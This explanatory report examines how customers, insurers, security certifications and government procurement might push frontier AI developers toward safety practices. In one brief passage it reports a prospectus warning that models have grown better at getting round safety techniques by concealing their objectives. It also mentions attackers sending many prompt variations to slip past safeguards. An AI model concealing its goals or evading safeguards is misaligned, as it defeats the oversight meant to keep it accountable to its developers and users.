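# Can buyer pressure and professional norms make AI developers adopt safety practices?

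## How outsiders without legal power can change a company's practices

A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the leading examples. A legislature can order these companies to test a model or guard it against theft. Their customers, insurers, employees and users cannot, but each supplies something the companies need and can attach conditions to it. A lever is any way that people who cannot legislate get a company to change its practices.

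Business customers can set conditions on a purchase. For example, a bank may refuse to sign a contract until the supplier agrees to delete the bank's data. Insurers can make cover conditional on precautions or decline to sell it. Professional bodies and research communities can treat a precaution as part of competent work and withhold publication, membership or respect from people who skip it. Staff can refuse a task or resign, and users can switch to a rival.

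How much revenue any of them can withhold depends on where the money comes from. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 to go public, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September 2026, and together they supplied 74% of revenue. Some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. The large accounts averaged about $2.2 million each, so losing one would hardly affect a company of that size. But the five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year. OpenAI has a bigger consumer business, but business customers now bring in more than half of its revenue too, according to remarks by its president, Greg Brockman, reported by 吕 (2026) in *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* for the Chinese outlet Yicai.

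### The chain behind every lever

A hospital might want its AI supplier to delete patients' records after processing them. Someone at the hospital has to care enough to insist on this against colleagues who would rather have the best model at the lowest price. The hospital can't tell from using the product whether the supplier deletes the records, so it has to rely on a contract clause or an outside auditor's report. It also has to be able to withhold the contract, and that threat is credible only if another supplier would do or the hospital could manage without one. Finally, someone has to check again the next year, because a supplier that adopted a precaution to win the contract can save money by quietly dropping it.

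A hospital can change an AI developer's practices only if it cares about safety, can verify what the developer does, and can switch to another supplier. If the hospital can't verify anything, the developer can make promises without keeping them. Even when the hospital can verify everything, the developer can apologize and change nothing if the hospital has nowhere else to go.

Each group's influence tends to be limited in a different way. Staff are well placed to tell whether a practice exists because they work where it would happen, but an engineer who resigns in protest loses that access. An insurer can ask questions at every renewal, though it has little reason to ask about losses it would never pay for. Users are numerous but see almost nothing of the company beyond its product. Professional bodies can discipline doctors and lawyers by threatening their licences, but they can't do the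 same to AI developers, who don't need a licence to train a model.

AI developers' customers can withhold money fairly easily. Sacra notes that companies often use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and move work between them as new releases change which performs better. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of Anthropic's revenue came from usage charges, so a customer can cut its spending sharply without cancelling anything. But unless the customer states its reason, the developer may attribute the drop to price or to a rival's better model.

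### When giving way pays

A simple inequality describes when a company that cares only about profit will adopt a practice that its buyers want:

q × m × R > c

q is the chance that buyers notice and punish a company for not adopting the practice, m is the profit margin, R is the revenue from buyers who insist on the practice, and c is the cost of the practice, including any sales lost by moving more slowly. R and c have to cover the same period. The left side is the profit the company can expect to lose by refusing.

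In one hypothetical case, buyers who spend $200 million a year with a developer insist on a security control that costs $5 million. They audit the developer, so q is 0.8, and the margin is 0.4. The developer has 0.8 × 0.4 × $200 million, or $64 million, at stake, so it adopts the control. In a second case, the same buyers want the developer to hold back a new model for further safety work, at a cost of $300 million. They know little about what happens inside the company before a release, so q is 0.1. The developer has only $8 million at stake, so it releases the model without the extra work.

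Better monitoring would not make the delay worthwhile for the company in the second case. Even if the buyers were certain to notice a refusal, the company would put only $80 million at risk. With perfect monitoring, the buyers would have to bring in $750 million between them before the delay began to pay off. The $5 million control is worth adopting once the chance of detection passes about one in sixteen, so cheap precautions can make financial sense even when monitoring is poor.

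The invented figures are similar in kind to real ones. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported from the company's filing that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and its adjusted operating margin was 15%. The right value for m is probably higher than that margin, because the cost of training a model does not shrink when a customer leaves. Sacra puts the quarter's revenue at 1.72 times spending on computing and infrastructure. If all of that spending went on serving customers, the margin before other costs would be 42%, but some of it pays for research and training, so the margin before other costs is higher. About ninety of Anthropic's average large customers would have to act together to bring R to $200 million a year. The delay in the second case is modest, because $300 million is less than two days of the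 company's third-quarter sales.

For levers other than purchasing, the value of whatever the outsiders withhold replaces m × R in the comparison with c. For staff, that might be the cost of replacing a research team plus the months lost in doing so. If an insurer refuses coverage, the company carries the risk itself.

The inequality leaves out managers' own reasons for acting. Some adopt a precaution because they think it is right, or because it costs less than the losses it prevents. Observers can then easily credit outside pressure for a decision the managers had already made.

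It also assumes that buyers like the practice. If they dislike it, their threat to leave gives the company a reason to refuse it. If the buyers in the first case objected to the control, adopting it would cost the company the $5 million plus an expected $64 million in lost profit. Where some buyers insist and others object, the company adopts the practice only if the expected loss from refusing exceeds the expected loss from adopting by more than c.

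A company that enforces its usage rules strictly can lose sales. Anthropic told investors that customers it had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms generated 5% to 7% of revenue, and that tighter enforcement could affect growth (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue*, 2026). Based on the $33.2 billion in revenue that Sacra gives for the first nine months of 2026, that share is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Not all of it came from dangerous uses, since a breach of commercial terms may harm only Anthropic. Law-abiding customers can also push against safety measures, as they did in the 2026 dispute over Anthropic's retention of business customers' prompts, discussed in *Business customers and the handling of their data*.

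### Hidden quality and other people's losses

Two obstacles keep the left side of the inequality small. One mainly affects q. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains it with used cars. The owner knows whether a car is good or a dud (a "lemon"), but the buyer does not.

In Akerlof's example, the quality of cars runs evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. Every sale could therefore benefit both people. But at a price p, only owners whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of p/2 and is worth only 3p/4 to a buyer. As a result, nobody trades at any price. The cars would sell if buyers could see their quality, or if owners couldn't see it either.

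Most customers cannot tell a developer that spends heavily on protecting its models from one that does not, just as car buyers cannot see a car's hidden parts. The developer therefore cannot charge more for that protection. Akerlof observed that when buyers cannot judge quality, the returns to good quality go mostly to sellers as a group, which gives each seller a reason to cut corners.

Akerlof also listed remedies. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by no longer buying anything that carries it. Licences and diplomas let an outsider vouch for quality. All of these have counterparts in AI. Akerlof cautioned that such institutions tend to concentrate power, with ill effects of their own, and this applies to the AI counterparts too. Customers can only punish a brand for failures they discover. They soon notice wrong answers but may never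 learn that a copy of a model was stolen.

Large and well-funded buyers have this trouble as well. The procurement scholar Tillipman (2026) writes in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that US federal purchasing teams generally lack the expertise, test environments and access to classified threat information needed to judge a frontier model's hacking abilities themselves. Unlike Akerlof's car owners, the seller of a frontier model may not know its quality either. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well their aims match its own may decline. Somebody has to research what the developer does not know before an auditor can pass it on.

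The other obstacle, which affects R, is the externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. In another invented case, a $50 million control would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, of which $10 million would fall on the developer's customers and the rest on other people. The control is clearly worth having, but even fully informed customers would pay no more than $10 million for it if they considered only their own losses.

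Customers would bear only part of the loss from the worst harms that frontier models might cause. Anthropic warned investors that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. This is one reason to look beyond buyer pressure. Profit-minded buyers seldom act to protect strangers, but an engineer who refuses to work on something, or a profession that condemns it, may be doing so.

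### Six kinds of practice

"Safety practice" covers measures that differ a good deal in cost and in who can see them.

- Data handling is a matter of what the supplier keeps, for how long, and who may read it. Under zero data retention (ZDR), for example, a supplier does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them.
- Product security means the defences of the service the customer actually uses, such as encrypting stored conversations with keys that the customer controls.
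- Safeguards on use are meant to stop people turning a model to harmful ends. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* describes automated classifiers that look for patterns across many requests, because an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that a single one gets through.
- Testing before release looks for dangerous abilities while the developer can still hold the model back. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the US Commerce Department, had reported more than 40 assessments by mid-2026, some of them on unreleased models, as Tillipman recounts.
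- Protection of model weights guards the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A developer might let only a few people and machines read the files.
- Decisions on training, internal use and pace include whether to train a stronger model at all, how far to let models do the company's own research, and whether to slow down. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a refusal to slow the frontier alone: Anthropic would do it only if the rest of the industry did too.

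Contracts and audits can cover how a company handles its customers' data, and customers have an obvious stake in that. But few customers can see a developer's training decisions, and a bad one could harm anyone, not just customers.

### Telling a lever's effect from other causes

Companies change their practices for many reasons, such as to fix a flaw they found themselves, to copy a competitor, or to head off a law. Four tests help to tell these reasons apart, but none is conclusive on its own.

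The first thing to check is timing, because a change that a company had under way before anyone objected owes little to the objection. But timing can easily mislead us into blaming one customer grievance when other causes also fit the dates. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from about 144% to about 47% in the third quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz lists several possible causes, all consistent with the timing: trouble over data retention, unpopular model releases, an impressive rival from OpenAI and a seasonal lull.

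Comparing a company with similar firms helps narrow down why it changed its practices. If a company facing angry customers changed course and a rival without them did not, the customers probably mattered. If both changed in the same month, a common cause is more likely.

The company's stated reason for a change is also evidence, but it is weak evidence because managers like to present concessions as matters of principle. A reason given to investors in a securities filing deserves more weight than one in a press release, because a misleading filing can bring legal liability. Customers' reasons need the same scrutiny. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models from Anthropic to OpenAI in 2026 for reasons unrelated to safety. Sacra connects the move with Anthropic's entry into Spellbook's own market.

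If lawmakers are threatening to act, for example with a pending bill, a company that takes a voluntary step may be responding more to that threat than to any customer. Tillipman makes this point about AI developers, saying that agreeing to a voluntary regime is the best argument against a mandatory one.

That last test is hardest to apply to governments, which both buy and legislate. Tillipman describes the US government as the largest buyer, the rule writer and the gatekeeper to federal business all at once. Government purchasing still counts as a lever because it works like any other sale. The agency offers money on conditions, the supplier can decline and sell elsewhere, and no legislature has to vote. For instance, a 2026 executive order on testing frontier models before release expressly created no licensing scheme, yet agencies could still favour bidders who take part in the testing.

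A government buyer is no longer an outsider without legal power when it uses powers that private buyers lack. In February 2026, President Trump announced that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused a demand to allow every lawful use of its models, including fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A private customer could also have stopped buying, but it could not have designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, as the Department of War did. Nolan reported that the company told investors the dispute might lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases. In this case, the government was using its pressure against a safeguard.

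## Security certifications and supplier questionnaires

Business customers who cannot judge a supplier's security themselves usually ask for an outside assessment. A certification is an outside assessor's statement that an organisation meets a named standard within a stated scope. Businesses also use the term for audit reports such as SOC 2, an American format for security audits, although these are not strictly certificates.

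A company can lose a sale because it lacks a security certificate. In June 2026 Scytale, which sells compliance services, sent an LED truck through New York Tech Week to warn start-ups about prospective customers who ask for a SOC 2 report (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing deals*). Scytale profits from that worry, but better evidence from Britain also suggests that buyers require certificates. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials Impact Evaluation* surveyed 606 organisations that held, or had held, the country's basic cyber-security certificate. These organisations reported that a third of the contracts they had entered into over the previous year required it.

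### From questionnaire to signed contract

Suppose a bank wants a customer-service assistant from a start-up that built it on a frontier model. The bank's security team first sends the start-up a questionnaire, perhaps two hundred questions long. The questions cover whether staff need a second factor to log in, how fast the start-up repairs serious flaws, and which other companies will handle the bank's data. Some questions may now concern AI. Kairinos (2026), who runs a company that sells monitoring of model outputs, wrote in *AI Safety Is Becoming a Sales Enabler* that purchasing teams have started to ask how suppliers monitor those outputs and what happens when a model behaves unexpectedly.

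The start-up has an incentive to present itself favorably, so the bank asks for evidence, and the start-up sends its SOC 2 report under a confidentiality agreement. An analyst at the bank checks that the audit is recent and covered this assistant rather than an older product, and that the auditor found no serious failures. The analyst also looks for suppliers that the audit left out. The start-up's auditor probably never examined the frontier developer, whose servers will process every customer's question, so the bank needs evidence about the developer as well. The bank may have to get this through the start-up. OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, for example, offers the company's SOC 2 report only to customers with an account.

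The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how easily people can get round a frontier model's safeguards, but it does not assess how the model will affect a particular organisation, as the business magazine Raconteur points out. The bank still has to find out whether its assistant, as configured, might reveal one customer's balance to another.

The lawyers then write the answers into the contract. The start-up agrees to keep its certification, send next year's report and tell the bank about any breach within a fixed time. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advises auditors in its *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* to confirm that a buyer's purchasing policies and contracts include such requirements. The bank may also insist on a flow-down clause, a term that a supplier must also impose on its own subcontractors. Frontier developers make similar demands of their own suppliers.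 Anthropic requires vendors that store or process its data to undergo independent security audits and hold recognised certifications. Its suppliers must also apply standards equivalent to its vendor code in their own supply chains.

Certificates and audit reports save buyers work. In the British survey, 48% of organisations in the Cyber Essentials scheme said they spend less time checking a potential supplier that has the certificate. But if the bank's analyst only checks that a report exists, the start-up can win the contract with a careless audit as easily as with a thorough one.

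### How the audits work

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria for SOC 2 in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity (whether a system processes data completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy. Only security is required. The company being audited decides which other categories to include, writes the description of its system, and picks and pays the accounting firm. It also designs its own controls. For example, the criteria require it to restrict access to its systems, and the auditor judges whether its way of doing so is good enough. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months.

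Auditors test samples, so a clean result can hide a control that fails fairly often. If a company promises to close departing employees' accounts within a day but misses the deadline 5% of the time, an auditor who picks 25 departures at random has a 28% chance of finding no failures (0.95 to the power of 25). With 60 departures, the chance falls to about 5%. The Type II report lists any failures the auditor finds, but the company may still get a favourable opinion if the auditor thinks it met the criterion overall. Careful buyers therefore read the list as well as the opinion. Neither contains a forecast for next year or a comparison with competitors.

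ISO 27001 is an international standard for running an information security management system. It requires a company to identify its own risks, decide what to do about each, assign responsibility, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 93 possible controls, and the company records in a Statement of Applicability which ones it uses and justifies leaving out the rest. The company chooses the scope of the certification and pays a certification body, normally one that a national accreditation body supervises. Certificates last three years, with shorter checks in between.

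The small print on these certificates limits what they cover and what they assure. One that EY CertifyPoint (2024) issued to Google applied only to the assets, services and locations in its scope section. EY CertifyPoint (2026) cautioned on another Google certificate, for the quality-management standard ISO 9001, that because assessors work from samples, the document is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the company.

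ISO 42001, published in 2023, applies the ISO 27001 method to managing AI systems. The company again sets the scope and hires the assessor.

The payment card industry's standard, PCI DSS, is enforced much more strictly. The big card networks founded the council that writes it, and it applies to any business that stores, processes or transmits card data. A business can't narrow the scope by leaving out the systems that handle card payments. The networks can fine the bank that handles a non-compliant merchant's card payments, and the bank usually passes the fine on. A merchant that stays non-compliant can lose the ability to take cards. Merchants still pay their own assessors, and smaller ones fill in a self-assessment, so false passes happen here too. In 2009 Visa removed the payment processor Heartland from its list of compliant providers after thieves had stolen card data from it, although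 an assessor had passed Heartland the year before. In this case, though, a company with power over Heartland's business acted on the failure. Card networks and their member banks have a reason to enforce the standard because card fraud harms them too.

### Evidence on whether certificates track quality

The best-known test of a certificate against actual behaviour is Edelman's (2009) *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, which studied privacy seals on websites. TRUSTe sold a seal for up to $7,999 a year to sites that met its privacy rules, relying mainly on what the sites reported about themselves. The paper compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million of the most visited. It used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited each site, gave every form a fresh email address to measure the junk mail that followed, and installed downloads on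 a virtual computer to check for spyware.

Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 were untrustworthy by this measure, or 5.4%. Among the sites without one the figure was 2.5%. Edelman puts the condition for a useful seal in terms of probabilities:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

The seal is a reason to trust a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data they were less likely to, with about 0.17% of trustworthy sites holding the seal compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site less on seeing the seal.

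Large commercial sites might both seek seals and fail automated tests more often, because they have more forms and downloads to test. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with forms or downloads. The gap shrank but remained statistically significant. It also persisted with controls for a site's popularity and type.

Edelman suggests that sites still pay for a seal like that because visitors are slow to learn to ignore it, so later members benefit from the good reputation of the first ones. The membership lists are consistent with this explanation. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. This share is lower than the 5.4% figure because it covers all members rather than only the popular ones. The trend is less certain than the main result because Edelman had to judge the early members by their later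 conduct.

TRUSTe had little reason to be strict, because it earned a fee for each site it certified and nothing for a refusal. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change its practices. According to Edelman, the companies that founded TRUSTe wanted an alternative to threatened federal regulation of online privacy. They got one, at least for a while, when the Federal Trade Commission endorsed private seals in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

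TRUSTe (2006) replied to an earlier version of the study that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something before it got the seal. If so, TRUSTe may have improved some of its members even though they remained worse than average. Edelman could not test this because he compared sites with one another, not the same sites before and after certification. SiteAdvisor also measured spam and spyware, which TRUSTe's privacy rules barely covered, and Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Even so, the seal was a poor guide for visitors, who could reasonably have taken it to mean that a site was safe.

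BBBOnLine, a rival of TRUSTe, checked applicants in more detail. Only three of its 287 certified sites in the sample, about 1%, were untrustworthy. That rate is much lower than TRUSTe's, but it is based on very few untrustworthy sites, and the seal's apparent benefit was not statistically significant. Strictness did not make the programme a commercial success either. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants, had issued just 631 certificates, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

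The figures for Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme are more encouraging. The scheme requires five basic protections, including firewalls, prompt software updates and limits on access. At the basic level, an organisation assesses itself and an outside body verifies the answers. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing. The government's evaluation cites a finding that certified organisations made 80% fewer cyber-insurance claims in 2022 than others with the same policy. In a later speech, published by the government as *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister put the reduction at 92% and concluded that the scheme was working.

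The controls probably work. The evaluation cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues in which the controls mitigated 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities examined, compared with none without them. But the insurance figures don't show how much certification reduced claims. Suppose careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim in a year and careless firms have a 5% chance. If all the careful firms get certified and none of the careless ones do, certified firms will be 80% less likely to make a claim than uncertified firms, even if the scheme changes nothing.

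Organisations that seek certification may well be more worried about security to begin with. Just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in early 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. Those in the scheme rated their worry about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 for organisations that had never joined. They also thought they would very likely have adopted the controls anyway. The evaluators suspected that this answer was overconfident, because some organisations told interviewers that certification had exposed weaknesses they didn't know they had.

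Of the organisations surveyed, 35% first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. Researchers could run a fairer test by comparing claims at firms that had to certify under such a rule with claims at similar firms just outside it, before and after it took effect. This would remove much of the selection bias, because the firms would not have chosen certification out of caution. The evaluation's surveys and the raw claims figures can't remove that bias.

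The survey also suggests that a more prestigious certificate does not guarantee basic security. Of the 53 organisations that held ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five basic controls. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but the result is unsurprising for a standard that lets each company choose its scope and justify leaving controls out.

### The allegations against Delve

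A certificate is worthless if nobody does the audit. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver (2026), alleged in *Delve* that Delve, a start-up that sold automated compliance, produced fake evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for them, and used audit firms that approved reports without real checks. *The Delve Scandal*, by Captain Compliance, another compliance vendor, traces the claims to a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports. An analysis of 494 SOC 2 reports allegedly found conclusions written in advance. Delve's packages, which could combine SOC 2 with ISO 27001, cost as little as $6,000 to $15,000.

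Delve disputes the allegations and attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Shared wording is weak evidence on its own because auditors reuse text. Identical test results at different companies, or results dated before the tests, would be much harder to explain. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, the accountant Blake Oliver found the claims specific enough to take seriously but had not verified them. Several customers, including the AI coding company Lovable, nonetheless announced they were moving to rival platforms.

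Those customers may have the most to lose. Legal liability for a false report could fall on the companies that relied on it, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). A buyer who has received a false report is little better off, because the report was meant to replace the buyer's own checks. Even if the allegations prove false, a start-up that needs a report to close a sale still has reason to want it fast and cheap, and a buyer in a hurry may not ask who signed it.

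### What the frontier developers' certificates cover

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all hold the certificates that business buyers commonly request. The companies' own pages describe the scope as follows.

| Developer | Certificate or report | Stated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SOC 2 Type II | The API, through which other software uses its models, and business versions of ChatGPT |
| OpenAI | ISO 27001 | The API and several business versions of ChatGPT |
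| OpenAI | ISO 42001 | Consumer and business AI products and models |
| OpenAI | PCI DSS | Only the parts of ChatGPT that support delegated payments |
| Anthropic | SOC 2 Types I and II, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 | Commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API |
| Google | ISO 42001 | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Google | SOC 2, ISO 27001, PCI DSS | Gemini for Google Cloud, among other services |

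The details come from OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, Anthropic's list for commercial customers, Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* and a Google Cloud page on Gemini.

OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report runs from July 2025 to June 2026 and covers four of the five categories, all except processing integrity. The business services listed in OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) include Codex, the company's coding assistant, but not the free version of ChatGPT. OpenAI also displays a Cloud Security Alliance badge that is labeled in small print as a self-assessment.

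Nearly everything in the table is a product or the infrastructure behind one. The software reseller Carahsoft's *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude* (2026) describes Anthropic's SOC 2 audit as covering the production environment, where the company runs Claude for customers. A bank needs to know about that environment because its data goes there. The audit gives no assurance about the separate computers on which a developer trains its next model or stores experimental ones. Google's ISO 42001 list also omits Google DeepMind, the unit that trains the Gemini models.

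OpenAI's ISO 42001 certificate has the broadest scope because it includes models as well as products and covers the company as a producer of AI. How much that scope covers in practice depends on what an assessor has to check.

### ISO 42001 and AIUC-1, requirement by requirement

The body of ISO 42001 sets out the management system. Leaders must adopt an AI policy, assess risks, give people the resources to deal with them, audit the results and fix problems. An annex lists 38 controls in nine areas.

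- Policies (three controls) and internal organisation (two): the company writes and reviews its AI policy, assigns roles, and gives staff a way to report concerns.
- Resources (five): it records the data, tools, computers and people that its AI systems depend on. The records might cover the machines that hold model weights, but no control deals specifically with stopping someone from stealing them.
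- Impact assessment (four): it considers how its systems could affect individuals, groups and society, and documents the findings. A developer could examine help with biological weapons under this heading. Nothing in the controls singles out that danger or fixes a level of risk at which the developer must stop.
- Life cycle (nine): it sets objectives for responsible development, documents the design, tests the system, plans its release and monitors it afterwards. The company chooses the tests and the pass marks.
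- Data (five): it keeps track of where training data came from, how good it is and how staff prepared it.
- Information for outsiders (four), responsible use (three), and relations with suppliers and customers (three): it tells users what they need to know, reports incidents and agrees who is responsible for what.

The standard treats model training mostly as something to plan and document. A developer could follow every control and still train a model that its own staff considered too dangerous, provided its procedures allowed it. Google Cloud notes that the standard does not mandate specific AI controls.

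AIUC-1 is a more concrete standard for makers of AI agents, systems that can take actions as well as answer questions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. The January 2026 version, reproduced in LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, has 49 controls.

Seven deal with data and privacy, such as keeping one customer's information from another. Nine cover security. One of the security items calls for encryption and access controls in the environment where a company deploys a model. This would help protect the weights there, but it doesn't cover copies on training computers.

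Twelve controls cover safety. The company must test a system internally before deploying it, using risk categories it defines itself. Outside testers must check at least every three months for harmful outputs, including angry responses, offensive content, bias and deception. Four reliability controls cover invented facts and unsafe use of tools. Fifteen accountability controls range from planning how to handle failures to telling people they are talking to a machine.

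AIUC-1 addresses dangerous capabilities under the heading "Society", which has two controls. One requires guardrails against the use of AI for cyber attacks, and the other requires them against catastrophic misuse, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The standard requires quarterly outside testing for offensive content, but not for either of these controls. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser warns buyers to look closely at how the safety and society controls were tested, because documentation alone can satisfy the requirement (Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*). AIUC-1 covers severe risks only through safeguards on use, and none of its controls concern whether to train a model, how far to use it inside the company or when to slow down.

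AIUC-1 could still put indirect pressure on frontier developers, because it requires agent makers to vet the companies whose models they use. But the vetting covers data handling, personal information, security and legal compliance, so it can again leave out dangerous model abilities and training decisions.

Zeltser worries most about AIUC's position, because AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, accredits the auditors, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. The vendor also chooses which agent to submit and which auditor to hire. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents. This gives AIUC a better incentive than TRUSTe had, at least for losses the policies cover.

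Frontier developers address the missing subjects in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies for testing models for severe risks and responding to any they find. Anthropic has two, described on the same page as its ISO 42001 certificate. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers dangerous capabilities, loss of control and the protection of model weights, and Anthropic uses it to comply with SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, and other regulation. Anthropic calls the other, its Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary. Neither is a condition of the certificates that a bank would ask to see.

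### When certification changes conduct

A buyer who relies on a certificate leaves the checking to the assessor, so q in the inequality q × m × R > c becomes the chance that the assessor catches a missing practice and the buyer walks away. If an assessor would notice a missing control only one time in fifty, a start-up with $1 million of profit that depends on its SOC 2 report has an expected loss of $20,000 from leaving the control out. It will buy the report and skip any control that costs more than that.

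Certification has the best chance of changing conduct when the required practice is specific, the company doesn't already follow it, and someone outside the company decides what the assessor examines. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, comes closest to meeting these conditions. The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme has a short list of specific controls, and because the government requires it for some contracts, it reaches firms that would not have sought certification on their own. For a small company with no security staff, the first audit may be the first time anyone has checked for old accounts or missing updates, though there may be little left to find by the fifth renewal.

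ISO 42001 gives a frontier developer some reason to follow its own procedures. If the company has promised that a senior manager will approve every release, an assessor can ask to see the approvals, but the company can rewrite the procedure. For a developer that already assesses risks and tests its models, the certificate may add little more than tidier records. The public lists of certificates don't show what each company changed to obtain them, so they can't be used to check this.

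Assessors could look further into model development if buyers wanted them to. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers* includes the choice of training data, model design and training processes in the scope of a provider's audit policy. But an auditor could fault a developer's decision to go ahead only if there were an agreed rule for when the developer should have stopped. A bank that mainly wants its customers' records kept private has little reason to pay for such a rule.

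## Governments as customers

Governments have more reason than banks to care about when a developer should stop training a model, because governments answer to the people a dangerous model might hurt. They can also have their own experts test models. Government buyers might therefore demand safety practices that certificates don't cover. But that depends on what officials want, and in 2026 the US government pressed developers both to submit their models for testing and to drop restrictions on their use.

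### From preference to requirement

An agency that wants suppliers to adopt a practice can require it, which excludes every bidder without it, or it can let every supplier bid and give extra marks to those that have adopted it. Tillipman thinks the scoring advantage is often more powerful at first, because suppliers start to adjust before anyone has announced a requirement.

Suppose an agency gives extra marks to developers that let the government test their models before release. One developer has a 30% chance of winning a contract that would bring it $10 million in profit, and the marks would raise that chance to 45%. Agreeing to testing would therefore add $1.5 million to its expected profit. If the agency required testing instead, a developer that refused would lose its 30% chance, worth $3 million in expected profit. A requirement gives developers a stronger incentive, but the agency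 may have nobody to buy from unless several suppliers already meet it, a risk that extra marks avoid. Once nearly every bidder earns the marks, they no longer help the agency choose between bids, and it can make testing a requirement with little downside.

The developer may also pay for the practice only once, while the marks count in every competition that offers them. Over twenty contracts like this one, taking part would be worth $30 million.

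Three US programmes show how such requirements have grown. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Congress passed the first version in 1986 but gave it real force only in 1998. Suppliers had to document how accessible their products were, and Tillipman writes that other public bodies and companies then began asking for the same documents. Many suppliers found it cheaper to build accessibility into one product than to keep a separate version for the government.

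FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, began in 2011 as guidance from the White House budget office on how agencies should approve cloud services. It gives agencies a shared security assessment, so they don't each have to repeat the work. In practice, cloud companies soon needed FedRAMP authorization to sell to the federal government, and Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2022. But FedRAMP's controls don't automatically protect private customers, because large providers such as Amazon and Microsoft run separate clouds for government work.

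A frontier developer could confine stricter data handling to a government edition of its product. A requirement on how it trains its models would be much harder to confine, because few developers would pay to train a second frontier model from scratch for one customer. A training requirement in a government contract could therefore benefit everyone who uses the model.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) applies to defence suppliers. It grew out of a 2010 executive order on sensitive but unclassified information. The Pentagon at first let suppliers vouch for their own compliance with its security rules. In 2019 it announced CMMC to have outsiders check, and the first version required outside assessments at all five of its levels. In November 2021, after hundreds of critical comments and an internal review, the Pentagon cut the levels to three and let all suppliers on the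 lowest level and some on the middle one assess themselves. The rule that put CMMC into contracts took effect only in November 2025, with a phase-in over three years.

Tillipman says industry pushback narrowed CMMC and delayed it for years, though a change of administration and the usual pace of federal rulemaking probably caused some of the delay. The narrowing did more damage than the delay, because the Pentagon had created CMMC after it stopped trusting suppliers to assess themselves, and then let many of them do so again.

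### Terms for companies that never signed

An agency might buy a document-search tool from a contractor that rents the underlying model from a frontier developer. The developer has no contract with the agency, but if the contractor's contract has a flow-down clause, the developer must accept the agency's terms or lose the sale. The Department of Energy's 2026 clause on "unbiased AI" flows down to subcontractors at every tier.

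Contractors often pass contract terms down to their suppliers even when they aren't required to. If a failure further down the supply chain makes a contractor's certification of compliance to the government false, the contractor can face claims under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages. Tillipman expects contractors to protect themselves by demanding that the companies whose models they use cooperate with audits, report incidents and accept limits on training.

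Flow-down requirements can also apply to a company that can't comply. Someone who publishes a model for anyone to download doesn't know which contractors use it and can't control what they do with it. This problem dominated the argument over the federal government's main AI purchasing clause.
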